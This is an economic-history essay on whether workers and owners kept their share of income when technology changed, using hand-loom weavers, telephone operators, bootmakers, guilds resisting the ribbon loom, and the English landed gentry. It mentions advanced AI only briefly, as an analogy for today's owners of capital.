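### Weak bargaining power or too many weavers?

David Ricardo at first expected machinery to help workers, and told the Commons so in 1819. Spinning seemed to support his view, since many of the people displaced by spinning machines had found work in weaving. In 1821, he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to his *Principles* and wrote that his opinions had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers were a likely reason. Ricardo had entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the poor laws. That August, the Manchester authorities violently broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found the moment when Ricardo changed his mind. Some historians read the chapter as still hopeful about the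 long run.

Their own explanation starts from the difference between average output per worker and what one more worker would add. Wages tend to follow what one more worker would add. Suppose ten hand weavers make 100 pieces of cloth and an eleventh would add 10. With machines, two people can make the same 100 pieces, and a third would add only 5. Average output has risen from 10 pieces to 50, but an extra worker is worth half as much to the employer as before.

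Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks and bargaining power can restore the link between productivity and pay. New tasks that made extra workers valuable again became widespread in Britain only after about 1850. British workers also lacked bargaining power at the time, while factory owners informally agreed not to hire workers who had left another local employer.

The lack of new tasks helps to explain why weavers had no better work to move to. Oversupply explains the early fall in their pay better than the lack of new tasks does, since the trade was still growing and machines had taken little of the work.

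The evidence on bargaining power is mixed. Cotton factory workers' pay barely moved between 1806 and 1820 despite large gains in productivity, which supports Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. But Allen finds that the real earnings of building labourers in Lancashire, who had hardly more bargaining power, rose steadily and by mid-century were three to four times those of hand weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson see less improvement in building wages. For the economy as a whole, the estimates they review of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8% to 40%.

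The two explanations also overlap, because workers' bargaining power depends partly on how easily an employer can replace them. By 1835, workers could legally combine, and several speakers in the debate accepted that unions had raised wages in other trades, which Bowring said they did by restricting the supply of labour. Hand weavers were scattered across thousands of cottages in a trade that anybody could join. Unlike the guild masters of earlier times, they had no way to keep newcomers out, so a legal right to bargain would probably not have been enough.

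### Who bears the loss within a trade

The totals for weaving do not show whether established weavers or later arrivals suffered most, but researchers have followed individuals in two other trades.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies American telephone operators, nearly all of them young women, who connected calls by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced most local operators with dial equipment, one city at a time. The dates were partly haphazard. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not.

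After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%, but later groups of young women were just as likely to have jobs. More of them became secretaries and typists, or took lower-paid work in restaurants.

The existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross matched census records to family trees to trace women whose names changed at marriage, then compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had changed over. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the changeover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points.

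English bootmaking followed a different pattern. Hillary Vipond, in her doctoral thesis *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), sorted the job descriptions in British census records from 1851 to 1911 by task and linked individuals from one census to the next. As sewing machines and factories arrived, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. Existing bootmakers, particularly the men, rarely lost their jobs, and the craft shrank because young men stopped joining it.

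Platypus Economics explains that machines let a bootmaker produce more than four times as much, but cheaper boots also sold in greater numbers. Employment in the industry fell only from about 220,000 to 213,000 in sixty years, although nearly half the new jobs were in two counties. Vipond told the newsletter that she thinks the slow pace of change mattered because it let older workers finish their careers.

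The slow spread of power looms did not protect the weavers. Thirty years passed between Horrocks's patent and the 100,000 power looms of 1833, long enough for many established weavers to finish their working lives in the trade. But the number of newcomers did not fall. In the 1835 debate, a member named Baines urged weavers to bring up their children to other work. Young men in the bootmaking districts later chose other work, when more of it was available. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on new tasks, at least for people young enough to choose a trade.

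The older bootmakers may still have been harmed. The British census recorded occupations but not wages, so a man who kept his trade while his earnings fell would count as not displaced. Most hand-loom weavers in 1820 would also have counted as not displaced by that measure.

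## Guilds: organisation that could delay a technology but not own it

Guild masters had the organisation that the hand-loom weavers lacked, and courts punished people who broke guild rules. Campanella (2023) considers them a better parallel for resistance to AI than the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Guilds delayed some machines, in some places for several generations, but when the machines spread, people other than the guild masters seem to have owned most of them.

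### What a master owned

A town or ruler granted a guild the exclusive right to its trade within a certain area. The right often covered buying as well as selling. A weavers' guild, for example, might allow only its members to buy yarn, employ spinners and use looms in its district. A craftsman typically trained as an apprentice, then worked for wages as a journeyman, and could run his own workshop only after the guild admitted him as a master.

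Membership was often small. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the metal engravers' guild allowed at most 20 masters, according to Ogilvie. Admission could also be very expensive, which suggests how much membership was worth. The Paris grocers of the sixteenth century charged a journeyman about nine years' wages. If he then worked as a master for 30 years, and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on his money, he had to make nearly 60% more than a journeyman every year to recover the fee. This extra income was a rent that the new master had paid for in advance, so he would lose money if a machine ended the monopoly.

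He couldn't move this asset to a new industry, because it was valid only in one trade and one place. He had also spent years learning techniques that a machine might make useless, and Ogilvie thinks this gave masters another reason to resist new methods.

Rulers enforced guild privileges in return for a share of the extra profits, which they received as taxes, loans, gifts and bribes. Defending a privilege could be cheap for each member. From 1598 to 1760, one German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings each year on lobbying and outside disputes. If it had 100 members, this cost each one little more than a day's earnings a year.

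### The campaign against the ribbon loom

The ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, met opposition across northern Europe for more than a century. According to a book published in Venice in 1636, an early version in Danzig wove four to six pieces at a time, and the mayor, fearing unemployment, had the inventor secretly killed, though this story is hearsay.

| Date | Place | What happened |
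|---|---|---|
| After 1629 | Leiden | Ribbon weavers rioted and the town council banned the loom |
| 1661 | Holland | The authorities allowed the loom under conditions, after decades of restrictions |
| About 1670 | Basel | Weavers built a version of the loom and began to use it |
| 1675 | London | Rioters destroyed at least 85 looms |
| 1676 | Cologne | The city banned the loom |
| 1685 | German lands | An imperial edict banned the loom |
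| 1719 | German lands | Emperor Charles VI renewed the ban |
| 1765 | Saxony | The government openly allowed the loom |

The new loom threatened ribbon makers because one weaver using it could supply the customers of several others. Either ribbon would become cheaper or some masters would lose their work. Guild members could pool their money and influence to ask for a ban, and a town that shared in the guild's economic rent had a reason to agree.

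But a town's ban on the loom applied only within its borders. In Basel, the loom gave ribbon makers an advantage over their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel, and cottage weavers used it in the countryside. Guilds elsewhere then needed import bans to protect their local bans. Ogilvie notes that most European governments blocked imports of the cheap ribbons that Basel and the Netherlands made on the loom. Whenever customers got these ribbons anyway, a licence to make ribbon by the old method lost a little of its value.

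Silk ribbon making became the Basel region's most important employer in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, according to the exhibition *Silk Ribbon. Capital, Art & Crisis*. The country weavers did not get most of the resulting power. Ballenberg, a Swiss open-air museum, describes families who often kept their looms running for 16 to 18 hours a day and depended on the city's "silk barons".

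The bans may still have benefited the masters who obtained them. Eighty years passed between the imperial edict of 1685 and Saxony's decision to allow the loom. At an interest rate of 5%, an income that lasts 80 years is worth about 98% as much as the same income for ever, and one that lasts 30 years is worth 77% as much. Enforcement was never complete, so the benefit was smaller than this suggests. But a master in 1685 who expected the ban to hold had little reason to buy a stake in the new looms. The loss fell on those who came later, since a town that sells the same amount of ribbon while the whole trade triples loses two-thirds of its share.

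The bans are imperfect evidence about guilds. Leiden had restricted or abolished its textile guilds, but its ribbon weavers still got the loom banned by rioting. Cologne lost its lead in German silk to Krefeld in the late seventeenth century, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Manufacturing Silk (1750)*. The ban of 1676 may not explain this, since Hunley, in *Left Bank Silk Region*, credits Krefeld's silk industry to rulers who attracted Protestant merchants by tolerating different faiths.

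### William Lee's knitting frame

The most famous refusal of a machine rests on much weaker evidence. In 1589, Elizabeth I reportedly denied William Lee a patent for a knitting frame because it would ruin her poor subjects by taking their work. The World Bank repeated her supposed words, which have no known documentary support, in its World Development Report for 2019. Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) explains that the Bank's footnote leads to a history of Leicester, but the quotation does not appear in the online version.

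According to the Science Museum Group's *William Lee*, Lee failed to get a patent and died poor in France in 1610, but his frame soon came into wide use in London and Nottinghamshire. The refusal denied Lee a monopoly but did not ban his machine, so everyone else was free to copy it.

Even a real ban may not have had the purpose people later attributed to it. From 1686 to 1759, France banned printing cotton cloth and importing Indian prints. Writers have portrayed the ban as sustained protection for the older textile trades, but Crosby (2015) challenges this view.

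### When a guild can win

Desmet and Parente (2013), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, use market size to explain both the rise and the fall of guilds. In their model, a firm can switch to a technology that has lower running costs and a higher fixed cost, and that unskilled workers can operate. Its skilled workers would then lose their higher wage. They can form a guild, at some cost to themselves, and the firm must pay a further sum, Ω, to defeat it. The money might go on lobbying, guards or a move to the countryside. If Π is the profit from switching before the firm pays Ω, the outcomes are:

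- Π below zero: nobody wants the new technology, so the workers don't need a guild.
- Π between zero and Ω: the workers form a guild and block the technology, provided that their higher wage is worth the trouble.
- Π above Ω: the firm switches whatever the workers do, so a guild is useless.

Larger markets raise Π because they support more competing products, and competition lowers prices. At Desmet and Parente's benchmark value for how readily customers switch between products, the price falls from 2.1 times the cost of an extra unit with two products to 1.7 times with five. Each firm must then sell 60% more to cover its fixed costs, so firms become larger and can spread the cost of new equipment over more goods.

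A simpler example gives a similar result. Suppose 100 masters would each lose 10 if a machine were adopted, so together they would spend up to 1,000 to block it. The machine's owner would earn 0.5 from each household in the market. The masters could outspend him in a market of 1,000 households, where he would earn 500, but not in one of 4,000, where he would earn 2,000. If the machine also had a fixed cost of 300, it would lose money in a market of fewer than 600 households. The masters would succeed in blocking it in markets of 600 to 2,600 households, and the owner would prevail in larger ones.

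In this example the masters' budget depends on what they would lose, whereas in the model Ω is a fixed sum or depends on the number of guild members. The masters' potential loss might grow with the market. If the same 100 masters supplied all 4,000 households, each might stand to lose 40, and together they could spend 4,000. A bigger market would then give the machine's owner no advantage. Market growth helps him if much of it is beyond the guild's reach, as it was for ribbon makers in Basel, who could sell abroad while a guild drew its rent from one town or district.

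Desmet and Parente tested their prediction on 1,385 Italian guilds in 55 cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. Until about 1750, cities with guilds had a little over 35,000 inhabitants on average and cities without them around 10,000. By 1825, the cities without guilds were larger. In their statistical estimates, guilds were most likely in medium-sized cities, but this pattern became weaker, and often statistically insignificant, once they controlled for differences between states or between cities.

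Another problem is that governments abolished 90% of the guilds whose reason for ending is recorded. Some of these abolitions followed conquest by revolutionary France, which had little to do with the size of an Italian city's market. Desmet and Parente reply that governments could abolish guilds only because the guilds had already weakened. That may be right, but their data do not record which technologies each guild blocked, so the data cannot show that guilds weakened because they lost disputes over machines.

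### Did guilds hold back technology overall?

Ogilvie thinks guilds did delay new technology. By 1782, 85% of Normandy's cotton manufacturing, and all of its woollen, paper, glass and chemical industries, operated in small areas without guilds. In the Rhineland, entrepreneurs avoided guild opposition to English textile machines by getting factory permits from neighbouring states. Places without guilds may have had other advantages, but her example from Brno, in the Czech lands, compares one town before and after its guilds lost power. The woollen industry there grew as soon as the weavers' guilds lost control over entry and technology in the 1760s.

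The economic historian S. R. Epstein argued that guilds existed mainly to train people. Compulsory apprenticeship passed on skills, travelling journeymen carried techniques between towns, and a guild's monopoly could let inventors keep part of the gain from their inventions. *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak, 2008) collects case studies that support a more favourable view of guilds. Ulrich Pfister's chapter on the ribbon loom concludes that guilds helped train the workers the loom needed, even though guild members might oppose it.

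Francesca Trivellato's chapter describes how Venice's glassblowers' guild grew from 162 masters in 1674 to more than 250 a century later, although many were out of work. She also discusses the historian Richard Rapp's argument that Venice's economic decline was relative rather than absolute, and that its government was more to blame than its guilds. Venice may therefore have lost share without becoming poorer.

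Ogilvie answers that most specialised craftsmen belonged to guilds, so some inventors were bound to be members. She also doubts that guilds trained people well. Fewer than a tenth of the masters admitted to the ribbon makers' guild of Rouen had served a guild apprenticeship, and more than half were masters' sons who had not. England and the Low Countries, among the most innovative economies in Europe, did not require journeymen to travel, while the less innovative German lands did.

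According to *The trouble with guilds*, the worsted guilds in one of Ogilvie's German cases imposed quotas in 1611 and later tightened them. This contradicts Epstein, who had argued that masters there could take as many apprentices as they liked, so the guilds did not restrict entry.

The two sides are closer on machines that replaced labour. Epstein and Prak conclude that guilds were more likely to oppose such machines than other inventions, especially in hard times and where guilds had political power. Similarly, Desmet and Parente report that textile workers in the West of England fought a machine that prepared wool for spinning, but stopped resisting in 1795 after trade boomed. A guild could therefore be good at improving its craft and still oppose machines that would replace that craft.

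### Why masters did not buy the machines together

A guild could collect money and make rules for its members, so in principle it could have bought the new machines itself. Suppose 100 masters each earn 30 a year, of which 20 is what they could earn in other work and 10 is rent. With new machines, 20 people could make everything the guild sells. If the guild bought the machines and kept its prices, it would take in 3,000 a year, pay 400 in wages and spend perhaps 300 on the machines. Each master would get 23 from the remaining 2,300. With the 20 he earned by working, for the guild or elsewhere, he would have 43.

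Ogilvie's evidence suggests some reasons why guilds passed up bargains like this, though she does not ask the question herself. In the example, 80 masters must find other work. Most guilds excluded members of other guilds, so these masters would have been kept out of a new trade by the same barriers that had protected them in their own.

Guild rules also made a machine less useful to anyone who bought it. Guilds commonly fixed prices and output, and some limited the size of a workshop. These rules stopped masters from taking each other's customers, but a fast machine pays only if its owner can sell much more than before. In 1661, a German guild refused to put its seal on the cloth of Jacob Zeyher, who said his customers in Offenburg wanted cheap cloth. To use machines, a guild would have had to drop such rules or combine all its workshops into one firm. Machines would also have made it easier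 for a master to cheat by exceeding his quota.

Members' interests also differed. A master five years from retirement would gain more from a ban than from an investment that took 20 years to pay off. A rich master with good contacts might prefer to buy his own machine and keep all the profit. Trivellato notes that in Venice merchants usually favoured labour-saving inventions while skilled artisans opposed them. A ban was easier to agree on than a joint investment, because nobody had to put in capital or settle the size of each member's stake.

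The profit of 23 in the example also depends on the guild keeping its monopoly. If outside competition cut the guild's income from 3,000 to 800, it would have only 100 left after costs, or 1 for each master. Each master would then have 21, compared with 30 under a successful ban. Buying the machines was therefore worth more as insurance against the ban failing than as a way to keep the old income. A guild could also have agreed to the machines in return for a share of their earnings, as some modern unions have done, but its consent was worth less once production could move elsewhere.

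Lack of capital explains less here than it did for the hand-loom weavers. The 85 looms that London rioters destroyed in 1675 belonged to 24 owners, according to a history quoted in Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*. An owner with the average three or four looms had a much smaller business than a power-loom mill with 100. Ribbon looms may still have been too expensive for poor masters, but a guild that could pay for lobbyists year after year could probably have bought a few.

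### Masters who became manufacturers

Some masters did build large businesses, mostly where guild rules were looser. In the Flemish town of Oudenaarde, tapestry makers sold to an international market and hired workers in both the town and the countryside. Desmet and Parente report, using a 1541 census, that tapestry masters employed about 30 apprentices and journeymen each, while tailors, shoemakers and bakers, who sold locally, employed one or two. A few master weavers employed hundreds of people. They owned the part of the town's economy that had room to grow, though they had not bought a new machine.

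In 1650 the German state of Württemberg gave a guild-like company of merchant-dyers in Calw a monopoly over finishing and exporting worsted cloth, which other producers could not avoid. Weavers and rural traders then left the industry and it shrank, though the dyers may have kept a larger share of its income.

Also, only a few people in a trade could become manufacturers. If every tapestry master in Oudenaarde employed 30 people, only about one in 31 people in the trade was an owner.

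## Landed gentry: wealth tied to an asset that stopped growing

Land could not move and its supply could barely grow, whereas a guild master's licence lost its value when production moved to another town. Britain's landowners also had the capital that hand-loom weavers lacked, and they could borrow more against their estates. By the 1870s, estates of more than 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England, according to the economic historian Eric Jones.

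Landowners controlled Parliament too. Schonhardt-Bailey (1991), in *Specific factors, capital markets, portfolio diversification and free trade*, quotes an estimate that about 80% of the Parliament of 1841–47 came from the landowning aristocracy and gentry. Aristocrats held hereditary titles, while the gentry owned land but had no such titles. Neither poverty nor political weakness can explain why these landowners' share of wealth fell, so they are a good test of institutional lock-in.

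### Farmland's share of national wealth

According to *Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013), Britain's farmland was worth four to five years of national income around 1700, or about two-thirds of the country's total wealth, which was worth six and a half to seven years. By the early nineteenth century, farmland in Britain, France and Germany was worth three to four years of national income, or roughly half of all wealth.

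By 1910, British national wealth had reached 7.2 years of national income, including nearly two years' worth of foreign assets. Farmland would have made up only 14% of the total even if it had still been worth a full year's income, which is probably too high an estimate.

By the share formula, a fall in farmland's share from 67% to 14% means that the ratio of total wealth to farmland value rose almost fivefold. Over 210 years, that is a difference in growth rates of about three-quarters of a percentage point a year, which a landowner would hardly have noticed from one year to the next.

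English farmland prices rose for most of the first three-quarters of the nineteenth century, but other kinds of wealth grew faster, so land's share of total wealth shrank even while its price was rising. Prices collapsed only after the 1870s, when cheap foreign grain brought on a long agricultural depression. By the early 1900s they had fallen by almost two-thirds.

Newer research has lowered estimates of total wealth. Madsen (2019), in *Wealth and inequality over eight centuries of British capitalism*, finds that wealth fluctuated around five years of national income. Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and History*, reports that Madsen's figure for the years before the First World War is about four and a half years, compared with Piketty and Zucman's seven or so. Madsen argues that Piketty and Zucman counted some government securities twice and, for most of the nineteenth century, included southern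 Ireland's wealth but not its income.

Some of these corrections don't change farmland's share of total wealth, because an error in national income cancels out when we divide one by the other. Double counting does affect the share. If total wealth in 1910 was only 4.5 years of national income, farmland worth one year of income would have been 22% of it, which is still a steep fall from 1700.

But farmland's share of wealth differs from the gentry's share, because small farmers and the Church owned some of the land, and many squires owned other assets.

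### Land that its owner could not sell

Many families used an arrangement called strict settlement to prevent the head of the family from selling the estate. It usually began when the eldest son came of age or married and needed an income. His father offered him one, and in return the son agreed to inherit only the use of the estate during his lifetime. It would then pass to his own eldest son, who might not have been born yet. As a "tenant for life", the son could collect the rents but could not sell the land. A generation later, he would make the same bargain with his own heir, so each heir gave up the right to sell the estate before he inherited it.

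The deed usually also promised fixed payments to widows and younger children. Suppose an estate's rents were 100, and these payments and the interest on its debts took 40, leaving 60 for the head of the family. If rents fell by 30%, he would have 30 left, half of what he had before.

An owner could get round a settlement by obtaining a private Act of Parliament, but this was slow and expensive. The Settled Land Act of 1882 gave the tenant for life a general right to sell the land, and a further Act in 1890 extended it. The money still belonged to the settlement, so he couldn't spend it, but Rothery explains in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* that he could now choose whether to reinvest it in land or in other assets. Unless the settlement allowed more, those other assets were limited to safe securities such as government stock and railway bonds.

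This reform came at a bad time for anyone who wanted to leave farming. Prices had been high in the decades before 1882, when many owners could not sell easily, but were falling by the time Parliament let them. After 1882, a shortage of buyers willing to pay a good price held back sales more than the law did.

Rothery cites the historian John Habakkuk's view that many gentry estates, especially those under 6,000 acres, were probably not settled even before the depression. Comparing these estates with settled ones of similar size would be the best test of whether settlement locked families into land, but Rothery's data do not allow it.

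### The land sales of 1910–21

Prices recovered shortly before the First World War, and landowners began to sell on a large scale, mostly to their tenant farmers. The usual estimate is that 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921. Rothery repeats the claim that this was the largest turnover since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, and possibly since the Norman Conquest. Wartime support for grain prices encouraged buyers until the government withdrew it in 1921.

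Historians disagree about how much land changed hands. F. M. L. Thompson, whose work on landed society shaped the debate, thought it was a quarter. The other well-known figure, six million acres, would be less than a fifth of England. John Beckett and Michael Turner have questioned the established account, and Thompson has defended it.

Even the highest estimate would not show how much landowners lost, because the sellers were paid for their land. Beckett also reports that in 1980 half the large landowners still had all or much of the core estate their families had owned a century earlier.

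The Strode family of Devon, for example, owned just under 2,800 acres in 1873, which brought in £2,726 a year. Rothery values the land at 35 times its rent, a return of less than 3%. In the summer of 1919 the family offered land at auction with a reserve price of £43,095. The following January, George Strode told his broker to invest £22,000. He put £15,000 of it into Australian state bonds paying 3.5% to 5%, and much of the rest into British government bonds and overseas railways. He wrote that he wanted to "invest and tie up the money", not to speculate.

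This was a sensible way to keep the family comfortable. The three Australian bonds paid an average of 4.3%, one and a half times what the land had earned in 1873. But a bond repays a fixed sum however much the economy grows, so the Strodes had got out of farming without acquiring much of what was replacing it.

### What landowners left when they died

Since 1858, the English state has published the value of estates that go through probate, the legal process for carrying out a will. Rothery used these records to follow 250 landowners from 124 gentry families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. All the families received at least £1,000 a year from land in 1873.

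The 250 landowners left just over £19 million in personal wealth, or about £78,000 each. The average varied by decade but did not collapse when farm incomes fell, and it rose sharply among those who died between 1910 and 1919. Rothery concludes that families maintained their wealth by moving into safer investments outside farming.

Rothery's averages depend heavily on a few people. The ten richest landowners left £7.2 million, or 38% of the total, while one man left £5. The sample also overrepresents large estates. Because Rothery chose families from a published directory of the landed gentry, he may have missed some that had already dropped out of the class. He did not adjust for inflation, although British prices more than doubled between 1914 and 1920. His findings are good evidence that the gentry were not generally ruined, but they provide little evidence about the gentry's share of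 wealth.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) uses every available probate for hereditary peers. It finds no decline in their wealth during the agricultural depression, either in real terms or relative to the rest of the economy, and dates serious decline only from the Second World War. By the end of the period, peers' estates had regained their Victorian value in real terms, but not in relative terms.

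A companion analysis by Bond and Morton covers 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years, and dates the decline earlier. Peers who inherited their titles after about 1922 left less than those who inherited earlier, whereas the series arranged by year of death turns down in 1935. The two accounts may differ partly because newly ennobled businessmen were joining the peerage. The published article finds that they were much richer than the old landed peers, which hid a decline between the wars. Average wealth across the peerage can therefore hold steady while its landed families grow poorer.

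In the companion analysis, the median peer in every decade still left more than £1 million in 2018 money. Bond and Morton found no reliable link between peers' wealth and farmland prices once they allowed for the wealth of the rich in general. Peers' real wealth rose while farmland prices collapsed in the late nineteenth century, and when prices rose at least sixfold between the 1930s and the 1970s, peers' wealth did not rise with them. Bond and Morton infer that peers had already moved much of their wealth out of land by the middle of the nineteenth century.

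They also conclude that peers lost ground because they were rich, not because they were aristocrats. This is only partly convincing. In their model of relative wealth, a 1% fall in the share held by the richest 1% goes with a fall of about 1.7% in peers' wealth, so peers lost wealth along with other rich people, but faster.

### What probate leaves out

Probate records are an awkward source for landed wealth, because for a long time they left out most of the land.

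| Date of death | Land the owner could dispose of freely | Land under settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1858 to the early 1890s | left out | left out |
| Early 1890s to 1925 | included | left out |
| From 1926 | included | included, but listed separately |

Bond and Morton excluded settled land even after 1926 to keep their figures consistent. *Where Is the Middle Class?* (Cummins, 2021) lists other gaps, such as trust funds, gifts made during life and jointly owned homes.

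The land missing from the older records could be very valuable. Twelve of Rothery's landowners died after the rules changed in 1926 and had both settled and unsettled wealth on record. Together, they left £921,502 in settled wealth and £208,858 in unsettled wealth, so the older records would have missed 82% of their wealth. Twelve people are too few to give a reliable average, but the omission is too large to ignore.

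Suppose a peer has 82 in settled farmland and 18 in other assets. If the price of farmland falls by two-thirds, his family's total drops from 100 to about 45, but his probate still shows 18. Bond and Morton would then find no link between his wealth and farmland prices, even though the family had lost more than half its wealth. They reply that rents from settled land eventually became personal wealth, so a fall in land values should still show up. That is reasonable, but a family could hide the fall for years by spending less or borrowing more. Their result is good evidence that peers owned other valuable assets, but not that falling land prices did them little harm.

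Probate records can also show a gain where there was none. Three successive owners of the Sutton estates, which included streets in Mayfair, left £45,000 in 1873, £149,539 in 1891 and £1 million in 1918. The last was a 27-year-old officer who had inherited as a baby. Rothery thinks his estate was probably outside settlement when he died, so the records included it for the first time. Rothery considers it unlikely that the family had sold much land or suddenly grown richer. A family that sold settled land and took the money out of the settlement would also appear to have gained personal wealth, though its wealth had only changed form. Rothery suggests that such sales help to explain the high figures for 1910–19.

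### What the historians of decline have shown

The older case for decline rests on estate accounts, letters, land sales and the histories of particular families. Thompson showed that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878, in some cases by half. He argued that by the 1920s land returned about 3% a year while securities paid 7–8%. David Cannadine described how families sold their estates, lost political power and took up paid work. But he found that a few great landowners remained extraordinarily rich into the 1970s, often because they had assets easier to sell than farmland.

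W. D. Rubinstein used probate records to compare landowners with the newly rich, and argued that few businessmen had bought large estates. Thompson replied that Rubinstein had overlooked buyers of smaller estates of 1,000 to 3,000 acres. Rothery's figures support Thompson on this point. The lesser gentry of Hertfordshire, many of whom came from banking, finance and the professions, left more personal wealth than the county's great landowners did.

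These historians established that farming incomes fell, many families sold land and landowners lost political control. They did not establish how common financial ruin was, because families in trouble left more letters about money than comfortable families did. Rothery, Bond and Morton have shown that ruin was not typical of the landed families they could trace, but they have not measured how the value of the estates changed, so neither side has a full account of landed wealth.

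### Owners who gained

Some landowners made a lot of money from industry because it needed something on or under their land, and coal was the most valuable example. A mining company usually paid the landowner a fixed rent plus a royalty on each ton it dug. Schonhardt-Bailey reports that from the early nineteenth century to the 1870s, royalties averaged 8–11% of coal sales, or six to nine pence a ton. British coal output rose from 15 million tons in 1830 to 49 million in 1850. At those rates per ton, annual royalties would have grown from about £0.4–0.6 million to £1.2–1.8 million.

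A landowner who received a royalty did not need to pay for a mining company's engines or predict which company would succeed. If output tripled, so did his royalties. Some gentry families received half their income from minerals. But most of the revenue went to other people, and only families with coal under their land could earn royalties this way.

Railways needed continuous strips of land, so a single owner could hold up a whole line. Companies paid landowners about twice the market price on average rather than fight them in court. In 1844 the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce, estimated that the excess cost of land made British railways £1,000 a mile more expensive than continental ones. Many companies also reserved shares for landowners, perhaps a fifth of the total, partly because landowning shareholders could help prevent opposition from their neighbours.

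Selling land to a railway was safer than owning its shares, as shareholders' losses in the 1840s showed. But the railway paid the high price only once, and an owner who spent the money had no claim on the railway's later profits.

Landowners near growing towns could lease plots to builders and collect ground rent, a payment for the site alone. When a lease ended, they got back the land and usually the buildings on it. By 1918 the Sutton estates were reportedly earning about £100,000 a year. The official survey of 1873 had recorded rents of under £14,000, but it left out London, and the difference probably came mostly from Mayfair.

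A few families also bought into industry directly. John Michael Williams, who died in 1880 as the richest landowner in Rothery's sample, had invested £90,000 in a Cornish railway and £35,000 in a bank, and owned shares in the New York Central Railway. But his family's money had come from mining, and a family that owned only ordinary farmland could not easily do the same.

### Why landowners voted for cheaper grain

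The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which kept up the price of British grain and therefore the rent landowners could charge. On 15 May 1846, the House of Commons voted 327 to 229 to repeal the laws. Landowners had enough seats to block repeal, so the usual story that industrialists defeated them in Parliament can't be right.

Schonhardt-Bailey argues that many landowners no longer depended on farming alone. A landowner with coal royalties and railway shares had less to lose from cheap grain, and might gain if free trade helped British exports. Political support for the Corn Laws weakened as more voters developed mixed interests.

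To test this, she scored constituencies from −1, where all recorded wealth or income came from rural land, to +1, where it all came from shares, trade or industry. She based the scores on a random sample of 346 people in the death duty registers of 1830 and 1850, and on income tax returns from 1814 and 1856. She compared the scores with MPs' votes, allowing for their party, the local economy and the effects of the 1832 electoral reform. MPs from more diversified constituencies were more likely to vote for repeal, and the result was stronger in the tax data.

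The evidence about change over time is much weaker. If diversification changed votes, MPs from the areas where it had grown most should have moved towards free trade. The results were mostly statistically insignificant, and the two sources gave opposite results for county and borough MPs. Schonhardt-Bailey also acknowledges that a high diversification score could mean an area had gained industrialists, rather than that its landowners had bought shares. She found that MPs' own sources of income were changing too slowly to explain the vote. Diversified interests probably contributed to repeal, but her data cannot show how much.

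Repeal also gave landowners warning that Parliament would no longer protect grain. But anyone who sold his farmland at once would have sold about thirty years too early, because land prices kept rising until the 1870s.

### Three losses that happened at different times

Landowners lost share of wealth, political power and personal fortune, and histories of their "decline" often treat these as one event.

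Farmland's share of national wealth was falling by the early nineteenth century, though landowners still ran the country and many were growing richer. The economic historian Peter Lindert found that titled families and merchants pulled further ahead of the middle class during the Industrial Revolution. Landed families with other assets may have kept their share of wealth for much longer than farmland did.

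Landowners' political power outlasted farmland's dominance of the economy. Schonhardt-Bailey found that business interests overtook landed ones in the House of Commons only in the 1870s. The House of Lords kept its power to block most legislation until 1911. Landowners lost this power as the electorate grew, whether or not they were still rich.

Personal fortunes declined last. Probate evidence indicates that peers as a group stayed about as rich as before until the First World War, and most were far from poor even afterwards. Anyone who uses the gentry as a precedent for how advanced AI might affect today's owners of capital should specify which of these losses they mean.

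### How much lock-in, taxes and new wealth explain

Lock-in did the most damage to families that had only farmland and could not sell it before prices fell. Piketty and Zucman estimate that British national wealth grew by 2.1% a year in real terms from 1870 to 1910, which multiplied it by 2.3. A family that kept only farmland, spent the rent and saw its land lose two-thirds of its value over those years would have ended with about 15% of its original share of national wealth, which gives a rough idea of how much lock-in could explain.

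If the family had been free to sell its land in 1870, had bought safe bonds that kept their real value, and had spent the interest, it would have ended with about 44% of its original share. On these assumptions, being tied to land accounts for about a third of the loss, and spending the income while the economy grew accounts for the rest. To keep its whole share, the family needed its wealth to grow by 2.1% a year after spending. The Strodes' bonds could have grown that fast only if the family had saved about half the interest.

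Lock-in explains only part of the gentry's falling share of wealth, because settlements did not stop owners from collecting royalties or investing their own income in assets that grew quickly. The richest families did both. Many owners also had good reasons to keep land that paid badly, since it brought them local authority and social standing, so a rule against selling made little difference to those who didn't want to sell.

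Taxes came too late to explain the fall before 1914. The modern estate duty, a tax on property at death, began in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, which applied only above £1 million. The top rate was 20% by the eve of the First World War, 40% from 1920 and 80% after the Second World War. A family that paid 40% of everything it owned every thirty years would need its wealth to grow by 1.7% a year after spending just to recover between deaths. At 80%, it would need 5.5%. Most families paid less, because the top rate applied only to the largest estates and only to part of each.

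Peers who inherited from 1920 onwards left much less than those who inherited earlier, but the new tax rates came at the same time as other losses. Piketty and Zucman estimate that British assets lost 1.9% of their real value a year between 1910 and 1950. When Bond and Morton took account of the falling share of the richest 1%, the tax rate at the time a peer inherited no longer had a clear effect. But the tax was one reason that share fell, so this result doesn't show that the tax was harmless.

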